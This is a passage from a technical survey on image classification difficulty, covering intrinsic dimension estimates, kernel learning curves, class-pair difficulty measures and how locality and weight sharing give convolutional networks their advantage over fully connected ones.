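| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 12 | 22 | 25 | 43 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 20 | 13 | 23 | 26 | 43 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 93 | 96 | |
| TwoNN | 15 | 9 | 11 | |
| Graph distances | 7 | 8 | 7 | |

All the dimension estimates are far below the number of pixels. Each ImageNet picture contains 150,528 numbers at the size used, and the highest estimate for ImageNet is 43. The nearest-neighbour method ranks the four datasets in the same order for every k, and its estimate for CIFAR-10 is about twice that for MNIST.

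The exact values are much less certain than the order. Pope and colleagues checked their method on pictures from an image generator with 128 input numbers. They limited the pictures' dimension by fixing most of the inputs at zero and varying the rest. With 10,000 pictures and k = 20, the estimate was 11.8 for 8 free inputs and 27.9 for 32, but it levelled off at about 31 to 32 for 64 and 128. Either the generator does not use all its inputs, or 10,000 pictures are too few to measure such high dimensions. A second test supports the latter explanation. When they added noise with 256 independent components to CIFAR-10 images, the estimate at k = 5 was only 27.6. CIFAR-10's true dimension could therefore be well above 26. Because the method underestimates higher dimensions by more, the true gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST is probably larger than estimated.

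The choice of method can even reverse the order. TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, gives MNIST a higher intrinsic dimension than both CIFAR datasets. Pope and colleagues had reason to distrust TwoNN, because it greatly overestimated the dimension of images generated from 10 free inputs, while their preferred method gave about 10. Estimates also vary for MNIST alone. For the digit 1, the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* give values from 7.9 to 84.7, though seven are below 16. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects earlier results for all ten digits, including a range of 7 to 13, an estimate of 9, and a network that reconstructed digits accurately from only five numbers.

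### Does a higher dimension require more data?

Images that can differ in more ways should be harder to classify, because a new image is easy to label when the training set contains a very similar one, and such matches become rarer. If the images vary along d dimensions, the typical distance from a new image to the nearest of n training images shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many images, which is about 8,000 times for d = 13 and 67 million times for d = 26. The number of pixels does not enter the calculation. *IdEst* (2026) cites a theorem by Konz and Mazurowski in which the same exponent, −1/d, relates dataset size to the test error of models that fit their training data exactly.

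Pope and colleagues tested this with their image generator. They produced pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, using 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, all at 32 × 32 pixels. For each number of inputs, they trained ResNet-18 on training sets of increasing size. They trained it on each set until it fitted every image, then measured its error on 1,700 test pictures. The network needed more training examples to reach a given error when the pictures were generated from more free inputs.

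They then kept the number of free inputs at 128 and resized the pictures to between 16 × 16 and 256 × 256 pixels. The largest version has 256 times as many pixels as the smallest, but the number of examples needed hardly changed. This suggests that CIFAR's extra pixels and colour channels do not in themselves make it harder.

Both results have limits. Freeing more inputs makes the dogs more varied in every respect, so the two breeds may also look more alike. The enlarged pictures only repeat existing pixels, so the experiment shows only that extra pixels do no harm when they add no detail. Real higher-resolution photographs contain more detail, which could make a task easier or harder.

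Real images provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Pope and colleagues resized MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, to the same format. They drew five random pairs of classes from each dataset and trained networks to distinguish the classes in each pair. Datasets with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more examples, but the order of some datasets changed when training sets were small, and the results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than expected from their dimensions. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 raised both its estimated dimension and the number of examples needed. The researchers concluded that dimension matters for real data, but that other properties do too.

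Dimension also matters in tasks other than classification. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) studies networks that remove noise from data. Its theory predicts that their error falls as n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Among artificial shapes of known dimension d, those with the same d had similar exponents even when their overall geometry differed.

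### What intrinsic dimension leaves out

CIFAR-100 is clearly a harder task than CIFAR-10, but its estimated dimension is lower (23 against 26 at k = 20). The record accuracies that Pope and colleagues list are 93.51% for CIFAR-100 and 99.37% for CIFAR-10, so this pair is an exception to the trend they note, that datasets with higher dimensions tend to have lower record accuracies.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 should have similar intrinsic dimensions because the estimate uses only the images, and both datasets contain similar kinds of photograph. CIFAR-100 is harder because a classifier must make finer distinctions, such as between five kinds of reptile, and has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. A measure of difficulty therefore has to include the labels. If someone replaced all of MNIST's labels with random digits, its intrinsic dimension would still be 13, but no classifier could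 predict the labels of new images better than chance.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows test error as a function of the number of training examples, n. In many experiments the error falls approximately as a power of n:

error ≈ C · n^(−β).

The constant C sets the height of the curve and the exponent β sets how quickly more data helps. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −β.

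In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020) measured the exponent β on two-class versions of both datasets. The MNIST task was to separate odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate two groups of five classes. They used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, which depend only on the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. They averaged the curves over 400 runs and fitted β to the largest training sets. For both kernels, β was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

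Halving the error requires a training set m times as large, where m^(−β) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/β). This factor is 2^2.5, or about 6, on MNIST and 2^10, or about 1,000, on CIFAR-10. If the curves continued unchanged beyond the standard training sets, halving the error would take about 340,000 digits on MNIST and 51 million photographs on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figure is very sensitive to the exponent β. Spigler and colleagues also predicted β by a second method, which gave 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10. They describe this as good agreement, which is true of the exponents, but the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error becomes about 7 on MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. We can safely conclude that kernel methods need far more additional data on CIFAR-10.

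The second method also helps to explain the difference. Each kernel learns a sequence of patterns, called eigenfunctions, in order as the training set grows. A pattern assigns a number to every image, and a weighted sum of the patterns can reproduce any set of labels. With n examples, the kernel learns roughly the first n patterns, so its remaining error is about the sum of the squared weights of the later ones. If the squared weight of pattern r falls as r^(−a), that sum falls as n^(−(a−1)), which gives β = a − 1. Spigler and colleagues measured a = 1.36 on MNIST and a = 1.07 on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 labels depend much more on patterns that the kernel learns late.

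Their theory also gives a rough idea of how much of this comes from dimension. In a simplified model with artificial data, β = 2s/d, where s measures the smoothness of the target function, roughly how many times it can be differentiated. Spigler and colleagues estimated d from how quickly the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as n grows, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. These values give s = 3 for MNIST and 1.8 for CIFAR-10, whereas setting d to the number of pixels would require an implausible s of about 150 for both. If both functions were equally smooth, the higher dimension alone would reduce β from 0.4 to about 0.17. The measured value for CIFAR-10 is 0.1, so in this model dimension accounts for part of the gap and less smooth labels for the rest.

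### Why the exponent also depends on the method

Because two different kernels gave the same exponents, it is tempting to treat β as a property of the dataset alone. The theory of Spigler and colleagues shows why this would be a mistake. In their model,

β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S) / d,

where α_T describes the smoothness of the function to be learned and α_S the smoothness of the kernel. If the kernel is smooth enough, the first term is the smaller one and β depends only on the data. If it isn't, the kernel limits how fast the error can fall. For example, when the function is extremely smooth, the error of a Laplace kernel falls as a power of n, while that of a Gaussian kernel falls exponentially. The data are the same in both cases. The equal exponents on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that both kernels are smooth enough for these datasets, but other kinds of model could still learn at a different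 rate.

Deep networks probably have larger exponents than methods that compare images pixel by pixel, meaning that their error falls faster as training examples are added. Spigler and colleagues cite exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for the best image classifiers on ImageNet, which is at least as varied as CIFAR-10. The tasks and error measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the exponent of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the weakness of pixel-by-pixel comparison. Researchers have also proved theorems on how many examples particular network architectures need.

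Two methods can have the same exponent, and so benefit equally from more data, but differ in accuracy. When Spigler and colleagues changed the width of the Laplace kernel on MNIST, the exponent stayed the same, but the narrowest kernel made more errors at every training set size.

### Predicting a learning curve from the data

To find a kernel's patterns, Spigler and colleagues had to compute the similarity between every pair of images in a large sample. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with a formula in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. They start from the images' covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. They then compute its principal directions, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary, and the variance γᵢ along each. Let zᵢ be an image's position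 along direction i, rescaled to have variance 1.

They propose that the kernel's patterns are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, and call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, and the kernel learns patterns with larger eigenvalues from fewer examples. The eigenvalue is the product of the variances involved, multiplied by a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For instance, the pattern z₁z₂ has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂, and the second-degree pattern in z₁ alone has c₂γ₁². The kernel therefore tends to learn low-degree patterns along high-variance directions first.

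The labels enter in the next step. Karkada and colleagues estimate the weight vᵢ of each pattern in the labels from 80,000 labelled images. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so the researchers first remove from each one whatever the earlier ones already cover. They then put the eigenvalues and weights into known equations for kernel regression. For n training images and a regularisation strength δ, one solves

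Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

for κ. If the labels contain no noise, the predicted test error is

E · Σᵢ (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² vᵢ²,

where E is a correction for overfitting that depends on n and the eigenvalues. The number κ acts as a threshold. Patterns with eigenvalues far above it add almost nothing to the error, while those far below it add their full squared weight. More data lowers κ, and so the error.

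The predictions closely match measured curves for several two-class tasks with real labels, such as telling vehicles from animals on CIFAR-5m (over 5 million synthetic images from a model trained on CIFAR-10) and odd from even digits on SVHN. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the theory also predicted how many examples a kernel needs to learn artificial polynomial functions. The theory must account for the uneven spread of variance across directions, because the predicted curve was clearly wrong when the researchers treated all directions as equally variable.

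The method is useful because it shows which statistics of the data matter, and because one analysis of the labels can be reused for many kernels. It doesn't save labelling, since it uses 80,000 labelled images, more than CIFAR-10 contains.

Karkada and colleagues also looked for the conditions under which the approximation fails, and found three:

- **The kernel is too narrow.** High-degree patterns then become too important, and the predicted eigenvalues and patterns no longer match the measured ones.
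- **Too few directions carry most of the variance.** This is a problem for kernels such as the Laplace, which have a sharp peak where two images are identical, but not for the Gaussian kernel. For the Laplace kernel on real images, the researchers had to even out the variances somewhat and rescale every image to the same length.
- **The data are not "Gaussian enough".** The theory assumes that the images' positions along the principal directions follow a bell curve. This is roughly true of CIFAR-10, less so of SVHN and still less so of MNIST.

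The theory's predicted eigenvalues and patterns match the measured ones less well on MNIST than on the more complex CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This makes the theory more useful for comparing different labellings of CIFAR images than for explaining the gap between CIFAR and MNIST. Karkada and colleagues don't define "Gaussian enough" precisely, so anyone applying the theory to a new dataset has to test it there first.

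The theory covers kernel methods, but it may also help explain how neural networks learn. On CIFAR-5m, fully connected networks learned artificial polynomial functions in the order that the eigenvalues predict, which resembles a simplicity bias.

### Easy and hard pairs of classes

A single measure of difficulty for a whole dataset hides large differences between its classes. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, shirts are much harder to recognise than trousers. Recent studies have therefore measured how hard it is to tell individual pairs of classes apart.

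Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure how mixed the labels of two classes are. For each image, they find the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that belong to the other class. They average this fraction over all images and over k from 1 to 22, then divide by the value expected if the labels were random. A score near 0 means that neighbours almost always share a label, and a score of 1 means that the labels are as mixed as random labels would be.

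They applied the measure to all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, using 512 images per pair, each reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The scores range from about 0.013 for the digits 0 and 1 to 0.277 for 4 and 9. Even the hardest pair is therefore much closer to perfect separation than to random labels, which helps to explain why simple classifiers do so well on MNIST.

Bae and Jeong then compared the scores with the behaviour of trained networks. For pairs with higher scores, weight settings that still fit the training data well became scarce closer to the trained solution. At a fixed distance from that solution, the average training accuracy was 97.9% for 0 and 1 and 89.3% for 4 and 9. These accuracies are on training images, so the experiment does not establish how well the score predicts test error. The score would also be harder to interpret on CIFAR, where two photographs of cats can differ greatly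 pixel by pixel. A high score there could mean that the classes are alike, or only that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, measure a task's difficulty by how much accuracy a trained network loses when every weight is replaced with +1 or −1 according to its sign. They trained an MLP with 64 hidden units on each pair of MNIST digits. Test accuracy before the replacement barely separates the pairs, because it exceeds 98% on all of them, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. Accuracy hardly changes for 0 and 3, but drops to around 50%, which is chance, for 1 and 7. Rearranging the connections while preserving their signs gives almost the same ranking of pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

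Jankowski and colleagues also tested two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, one visually similar and one dissimilar. As on MNIST, the network for the dissimilar pair was much less affected by losing its exact weights. Two pairs are too few to show how difficulty varies across the dataset's 45 pairs.

These measures capture different things and can disagree. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measures how many neurons have to work together for an MLP to recognise each digit. By this measure, 9 is the most complex digit and 1 the simplest. The digits 4 and 9 rely on the most similar sets of neurons, which fits their high mixing score. But 1 and 7 are among the pairs worst affected when the weights are reduced to their signs, even though 1 is the simplest digit. How hard a class is to recognise therefore depends on which other classes the model has to distinguish it from.

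## How can a score gap be traced to a model's inductive bias?

On CIFAR-10, an MLP makes several times as many errors as a convolutional network with comparable training. The obvious explanation, that the MLP cannot represent what the convolutional network computes, is wrong, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a 2 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter whose entries are f₁ to f₄. Applying the filter at its two possible positions is the same as listing the six pixels row by row and multiplying the list by this matrix:

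```
f₁  f₂  0   f₃  f₄  0
0   f₁  f₂  0   f₃  f₄
```

Each row produces one output. A fully connected layer of the same size has twelve free weights, which could take exactly these values. The convolution has only four because of two restrictions. The zeros enforce locality, meaning that each output depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The repeated entries are weight sharing, meaning that the same filter applies everywhere. A locally connected network has the zeros but not the repetition, so it would have eight free weights here.

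Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can. Training could in principle remove the unneeded connections and make the remaining weights equal. In practice it doesn't, so the gap must come from the architecture and the training algorithm together.

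### Shuffling the pixels

The permutation control tests whether a model relies on the spatial arrangement of an image. The researcher picks one random reordering of the pixel positions, applies it to every training and test image, and retrains the model. The images keep all their pixel values, and each position always moves to the same new one, so the reordering changes only which pixels are next to each other.

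Reordering the pixels of every image in the same way does not change a fully connected network's expected score. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all pixels, and reordering the weights to match the pixels leaves the sum unchanged. The starting weights are independent random draws, so the reordered weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones. Training then applies the same updates to the reordered weights. A convolutional network's weights cannot be reordered to match, because its filters always cover adjacent positions in the grid.

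*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) reports results for this control on MNIST-1D, a small synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) reports them for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ivan's convolutional network resembles VGG16, and the MLP consists of that network's last, fully connected layers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with Greydanus's results in the first row and Ivan's in the others.

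| Dataset | CNN, original | CNN, shuffled | MLP, original | MLP, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 94 | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

On every dataset, the convolutional network beats the MLP on the original images but scores below it on the shuffled ones, so its advantage depends entirely on the spatial arrangement of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 29.6 points before shuffling and trails by 2.0 points afterwards.

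Spatial structure matters on MNIST too. Shuffling lowers the convolutional network's accuracy there by only 1.3 points, but that multiplies its error rate by 3.6, about the same factor as on CIFAR-10 (3.8) and twice that on Fashion-MNIST (1.8). *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) reports a similar effect for ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Shuffling raised its test error from 2.2% to 6.0% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and from 1.6% to 4.6% with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

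In Greydanus's tests of other classifiers, the score of a recurrent network, which reads the signal in order, fell from 91% to 57%, while logistic regression stayed at 32%. A human expert's score fell from 96% to about 30%.

The shuffled images still contain useful information. Ivan's convolutional network confused mostly the same classes before and after shuffling, most often cats and dogs. Restricting it to a single colour channel lowered its accuracy by about 2 points on natural CIFAR-10 images but by considerably more on shuffled ones, so part of the 57% accuracy that remains after shuffling probably comes from colour.

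These drops do not measure how much information shuffling removes. Ivan used the same training settings throughout, and these may work poorly for shuffled images. When Ivan replaced the convolutional layers with two layers of widely spaced 4 × 4 filters, accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 rose to 62%, above the MLP. The MLP is also a weak baseline, as Ivan acknowledges, since Bachmann and colleagues reached 75.4% with an MLP using long training and augmentation. The drop within one architecture is therefore better evidence than the difference between the convolutional network and the MLP.

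### Locality or translation symmetry?

Shuffling the pixels destroys both locality and translation symmetry. In the original images, the pixels that form an edge or a loop lie close together, and a 7 shifted sideways is still a 7.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-Sharing Regularization*, found a way to remove locality alone. They shifted each MNIST digit by a random amount, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, and applied a fixed shuffle of the pixels either before or after the shift. Shuffling first turns each digit into a scatter of dots that still moves as a unit, so the translation symmetry survives without locality. Shuffling last removes both locality and the symmetry.

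The convolutional network is designed to give the same prediction however a digit is shifted. It scored 98.82% on the shifted digits, 97.98% without locality and 71.32% without locality or shift symmetry. The MLP scored 92.40% in all three cases. Removing locality lowered the convolutional network's score by less than one point, and removing the symmetry as well lowered it by another 26.7 points.

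However, this result depends on the task. Shakerinava and colleagues built translation symmetry into their data, whereas MNIST's digits are centred. On ordinary MNIST, shuffling lowered the score of Ivan's network by only 1.3 points. A network that must treat all shifts alike is also at a particular disadvantage once the symmetry is gone, because it has to ignore absolute position, which the MLP can use.

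A drop in accuracy under the permutation control shows that a model uses spatial structure, but not which kind. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels before cutting ImageNet pictures into patches lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 25.2 points. Yet a transformer that treated every pixel as its own patch, and so had no built-in locality, still worked well. The paper proposes that shuffling also undermines the sharing of weights across positions.

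### Why rotation symmetry costs examples

The reasoning about shuffled pixels also applies to a much larger set of changes. An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and one can rotate all images in that space. The rotation replaces each pixel value with a weighted mixture of all the values in the image, while preserving the distances between images. A photograph rotated this way, rather than turned on the page, would look like noise to a person.

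Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a fully connected network is unaffected by such rotations. Let W be the first-layer weight matrix, x an image and U a rotation.

1. The first layer computes Wx. If the image becomes Ux and the weights become WUᵀ, the first layer computes WUᵀUx, which equals Wx because UᵀU is the identity. All later layers therefore produce the same values as before.
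2. The gradient of the first-layer weights rotates in the same way, so the correspondence still holds after every training step.
3. If the starting weights are Gaussian, WUᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as W.

On average over starting weights, the network is therefore equally accurate whether all images are rotated or none are. If it can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn every rotated version from n examples. It cannot exploit relationships between particular coordinates, because the rotated versions don't preserve them.

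Suppose each input has d coordinates, only one of which is nonzero. That coordinate is either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of all new inputs have their nonzero coordinate in a place that was always zero in training, so their inner product with every training example is zero. A rotation-indifferent method uses only the inner products between inputs, so it can do no better than chance on these new inputs, and its overall error is at least 1/4. A network that applies one shared weight to every coordinate only has to learn the sign of that weight.

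The main theorem of Li and colleagues uses inputs with 2d independent Gaussian coordinates and the label

sign[(x₁² + … + x_d²) − (x_{d+1}² + … + x_{2d}²)].

A two-layer convolutional network can learn this task to a given accuracy from a number of examples that does not depend on d, while every rotation-indifferent method needs on the order of d² examples. The d² bound holds because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, and different rotations produce labelling rules that disagree on many inputs. Picking out the right rule therefore takes a number of bits proportional to d(d − 1)/2, and each training label supplies at most one bit. For a CIFAR-sized input, 2d is 3,072 and d(d − 1)/2 is about 1.2 million, compared with 50,000 training images. The theorem does not specify its constant, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

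Li and colleagues then tried a version of the task on real photographs. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the class labels with labels for whether the red channel's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is larger than the green channel's. The convolutional networks had ten channels in each hidden layer, and the fully connected ones had 3,072 or 10,000 units. The convolutional networks consistently generalised better, so the difficulty is not confined to Gaussian inputs.

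This label suits convolutional networks unusually well, and it does not test whether locality helps. Shuffling the pixels in the same way in all three channels leaves both norms unchanged, so the advantage must come from applying the same weights at every position. The experiment shows that a gap exists on CIFAR images, but not how much of the gap on real class labels has the same cause.

Another of their theorems is closer to the permutation control. It applies to fully connected networks trained with Adam or with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ₁ penalty). Some rotations of the inputs can affect what these networks learn, but changes such as reordering the pixels the same way in every image do not. Given a row of d pixels, two of them white, the task is to decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any method unaffected by pixel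 order needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error to 1/4. A convolutional network needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors with probability 1 − δ, which is about nine examples for a 99% chance.

### Locality and weight sharing in theory

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much each restriction helps. In its model, an image consists of k patches with d numbers each, so d now stands for the size of a patch. The pattern w* is an unknown list of d numbers whose squares sum to 1. To generate an example, one picks a label y of +1 or −1 and one of the k patches at random, places y·w* in that patch, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every number in the image. The classifier has to recover y.

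All three networks have one hidden layer of k units. A unit outputs zero unless the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a trainable threshold, which lets it ignore patches that contain only noise. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates the formulas for a CIFAR image cut into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so k = 64 and d = 48.

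| Network | Examples needed | With k = 64, d = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | 196,608 σ² |
| Locally connected | at least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) | 3,072 σ² to 7,168 σ² |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + d) | 112 σ² |

The lower bounds hold for training algorithms with the symmetries natural to each network, such as gradient descent. They arise because only one image in k shows the pattern in any given patch. The fully connected network has to find the pattern among all kd coordinates, separately for each patch. This takes about σ²kd relevant images per patch, and m training images supply only m/k, so m must be about σ²k²d. The locally connected network has the patch locations built into its architecture, so σ²d relevant images per patch are enough. The convolutional network learns one filter from all the images together.

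By these bounds, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least kd/(k + d), which is about 27 in the CIFAR-sized case. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra k in k + d comes from their analysis of gradient descent, so the real reduction may be larger.

The noise in this model is independent from patch to patch, whereas neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly correlated. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) studied how such correlation changes the benefit of weight sharing. They trained convolutional and locally connected networks to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional network on inputs with P positions. Without correlation, the locally connected network follows exactly the same learning path but takes P times as long. With correlation, the advantage of weight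 sharing can shrink or even reverse. If the labels are noisy and both networks use the same learning rate, the locally connected network ends with the lower error. If the learning rate is tuned for each network and each length of training, the locally connected network does better in shorter runs and the convolutional network does better in longer ones.

### Removing one restriction at a time

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, made the same comparison on real labels. He started with a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep network with eight. He removed weight sharing from each, then locality too. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 4,000 epochs with augmentation.

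| Network and dataset | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 87.05 | 85.86 | 78.63 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.79 | 86.07 | 63.62 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 62.51 | 62.03 | 51.43 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 62.26 | 55.71 | 35.51 |
| Parameters, shallow | 138 million | 147 million | 256 million |
| Parameters, deep | 1.45 million | 3.42 million | 256 million |

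Removing weight sharing from the shallow network lowers its CIFAR-10 score by 1.2 points, and removing locality lowers it by another 7.2. For the deep network, the drops are 3.7 and 22.5 points. Neyshabur concludes that most of the benefit of convolution comes from local connections. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. The regularising effect it analyses persists without weight sharing or pooling, as long as each unit takes input from only a small patch.

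This seems to contradict the result on shifted MNIST digits, where symmetry mattered far more than locality, but the networks differ. Neyshabur's networks have no global pooling, which averages a filter's responses over all positions, so even his convolutional versions can classify shifted copies of an image differently. In his shallow network, fully connected layers hold nearly all the weights, and weight sharing affects only the first layer. Weight sharing probably helps more when the data have shift symmetry and the rest of the network preserves it.

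The networks' parameter counts differ widely, and they can't all be equal if the networks share a layout. But parameter count alone explains the gaps poorly. The shallow convolutional network has 95 times as many parameters as the deep one but scores only 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. Another fully connected network, with the same depth and parameter count as the shallow one but a narrower first layer, reached 75.12% instead of 78.63%.

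Neyshabur searched the same range of momentum, weight decay and dropout settings for every network and kept the settings that performed best on validation data. The gap between networks still depended on the length of training. On CIFAR-10, the shallow convolutional network led its fully connected version by 11.4 points after 400 epochs and by 8.4 points after 4,000.

### Can a fully connected network learn to be local?

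Locality is useful, but fully connected networks do not learn it through ordinary training. Neyshabur cites an experiment in which d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019) embedded convolutional networks in fully connected ones and found that gradient descent had difficulty reaching the weights that express convolutions. Urban and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks to imitate a convolutional one, but this did not solve the problem either, and their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.3%.

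Neyshabur's remedy, β-LASSO, pushes the network to use few weights. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update every weight by gradient descent with an ℓ₁ penalty of strength λ, which pulls it towards zero by a constant amount.
2. Set every weight smaller in size than βλ to exactly zero.

With β = 50, the shallow fully connected network rose from 78.63% to 85.19% on CIFAR-10, just below the 85.86% of its locally connected counterpart. With β = 0, which leaves only the penalty, it reached 82.45%. Its first layer ended with fewer nonzero weights than the locally connected network's, and the surviving weights formed small clusters with gaps between them. Neyshabur suggests that adjacent pixels are so similar that sampling a neighbourhood sparsely captures more information with the same number of weights.

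Li and colleagues' theorems help explain why this works. An ℓ₁ penalty treats single pixels differently from mixtures of pixels, so rotating the input space can change the method's results, and the d² bound doesn't apply. Permuting the pixels still has no effect, since neither step uses a pixel's position.

Neyshabur's augmented training images, though, do carry information about position, because shifting or cropping a picture requires knowing which pixels are neighbours. Someone who received only images with their pixels shuffled could not make the same altered copies. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 70% on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network that made no use of pixel layout, and 78% after adding deformed copies of the training images.

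Later results with β-LASSO were weaker. Shakerinava and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and obtained 71.37%, compared with 69.20% for an ordinary MLP and 81.85% for a convolutional network. β-LASSO therefore closed about 17% of the gap between the two, compared with 78% in Neyshabur's experiment, perhaps mainly because training was ten times shorter. They also tried to make the network learn weight sharing by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs of weights, which pulls weights towards common values. This gave 73.50% on CIFAR-10 and produced groups of similar, shifted filters. On the shifted MNIST digits, it raised the MLP's accuracy from 92.40% to 95.04%, still well below the convolutional network's 98.82%.

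*Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) came closer to convolutional performance by giving each layer both a fully connected and a convolutional path. Training balanced the paths using an estimate of marginal likelihood, which favours models that fit the data without unnecessary flexibility. On CIFAR-10, most layers barely used the fully connected path, and accuracy was within 1% of the convolutional network's. The training data were enough to select convolution when it was provided as an option, which is easier than discovering it from scratch.

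Locality can also emerge from pruning. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, deletes its smallest weights, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and repeats. Pellegrini and Biroli found that the surviving first-layer weights of a fully connected network cluster in local patches. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024), Redman, Wang and colleagues investigated which property of images causes this clustering. They deleted 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, leaving 2.8%. Local patches appeared with ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, but not with artificial images that had the same average and pairwise correlations between pixels and no sharp edges.

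To find locality, pruning therefore needs both correlation between neighbouring pixels and the higher-order, non-Gaussian structure that edges create. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that fully connected networks trained on suitable synthetic images with such structure can develop local, repeated filters without pruning or a special penalty. In their data model, as *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) summarises it, distant pixels are statistically independent and the distribution is non-Gaussian. The theories of Li, Lahoti, Mori and their colleagues all use Gaussian inputs or Gaussian noise, so they leave out this non-Gaussian structure.

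### Fixed features and learned features

A trained convolutional network benefits from both its architecture and the features it learns. Infinitely wide networks make it possible to separate the two effects. Under a standard scaling, the wider the network, the less each weight changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden features stay fixed at initialisation, and training becomes equivalent to a kernel method. The architecture alone determines the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Comparing the kernels of two architectures shows the effect of architecture when features are fixed, while comparing a network with its own kernel shows roughly how much feature learning adds.

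*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) reached about 77% on CIFAR-10 with the tangent kernel of a convolutional network. The corresponding trained network, without batch normalisation and similar aids, scored about 6 points higher. The MLPs of Ivan and of Bachmann and colleagues reached 58% to 59% without augmentation. If these scores are comparable across papers, most of the gap between MLPs and simple convolutional networks is already present with the convolutional kernel, which learns no features.

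MNIST is a much less sensitive test. In Yadav and Bottou's experiments, a kernel support vector machine made slightly fewer errors than an MLP with one hidden layer, so the MLP's learned features gave it no visible advantage. Like the MLP's tangent kernel, the support vector machine's kernel has fixed features and ignores pixel layout, though the two kernels are different.

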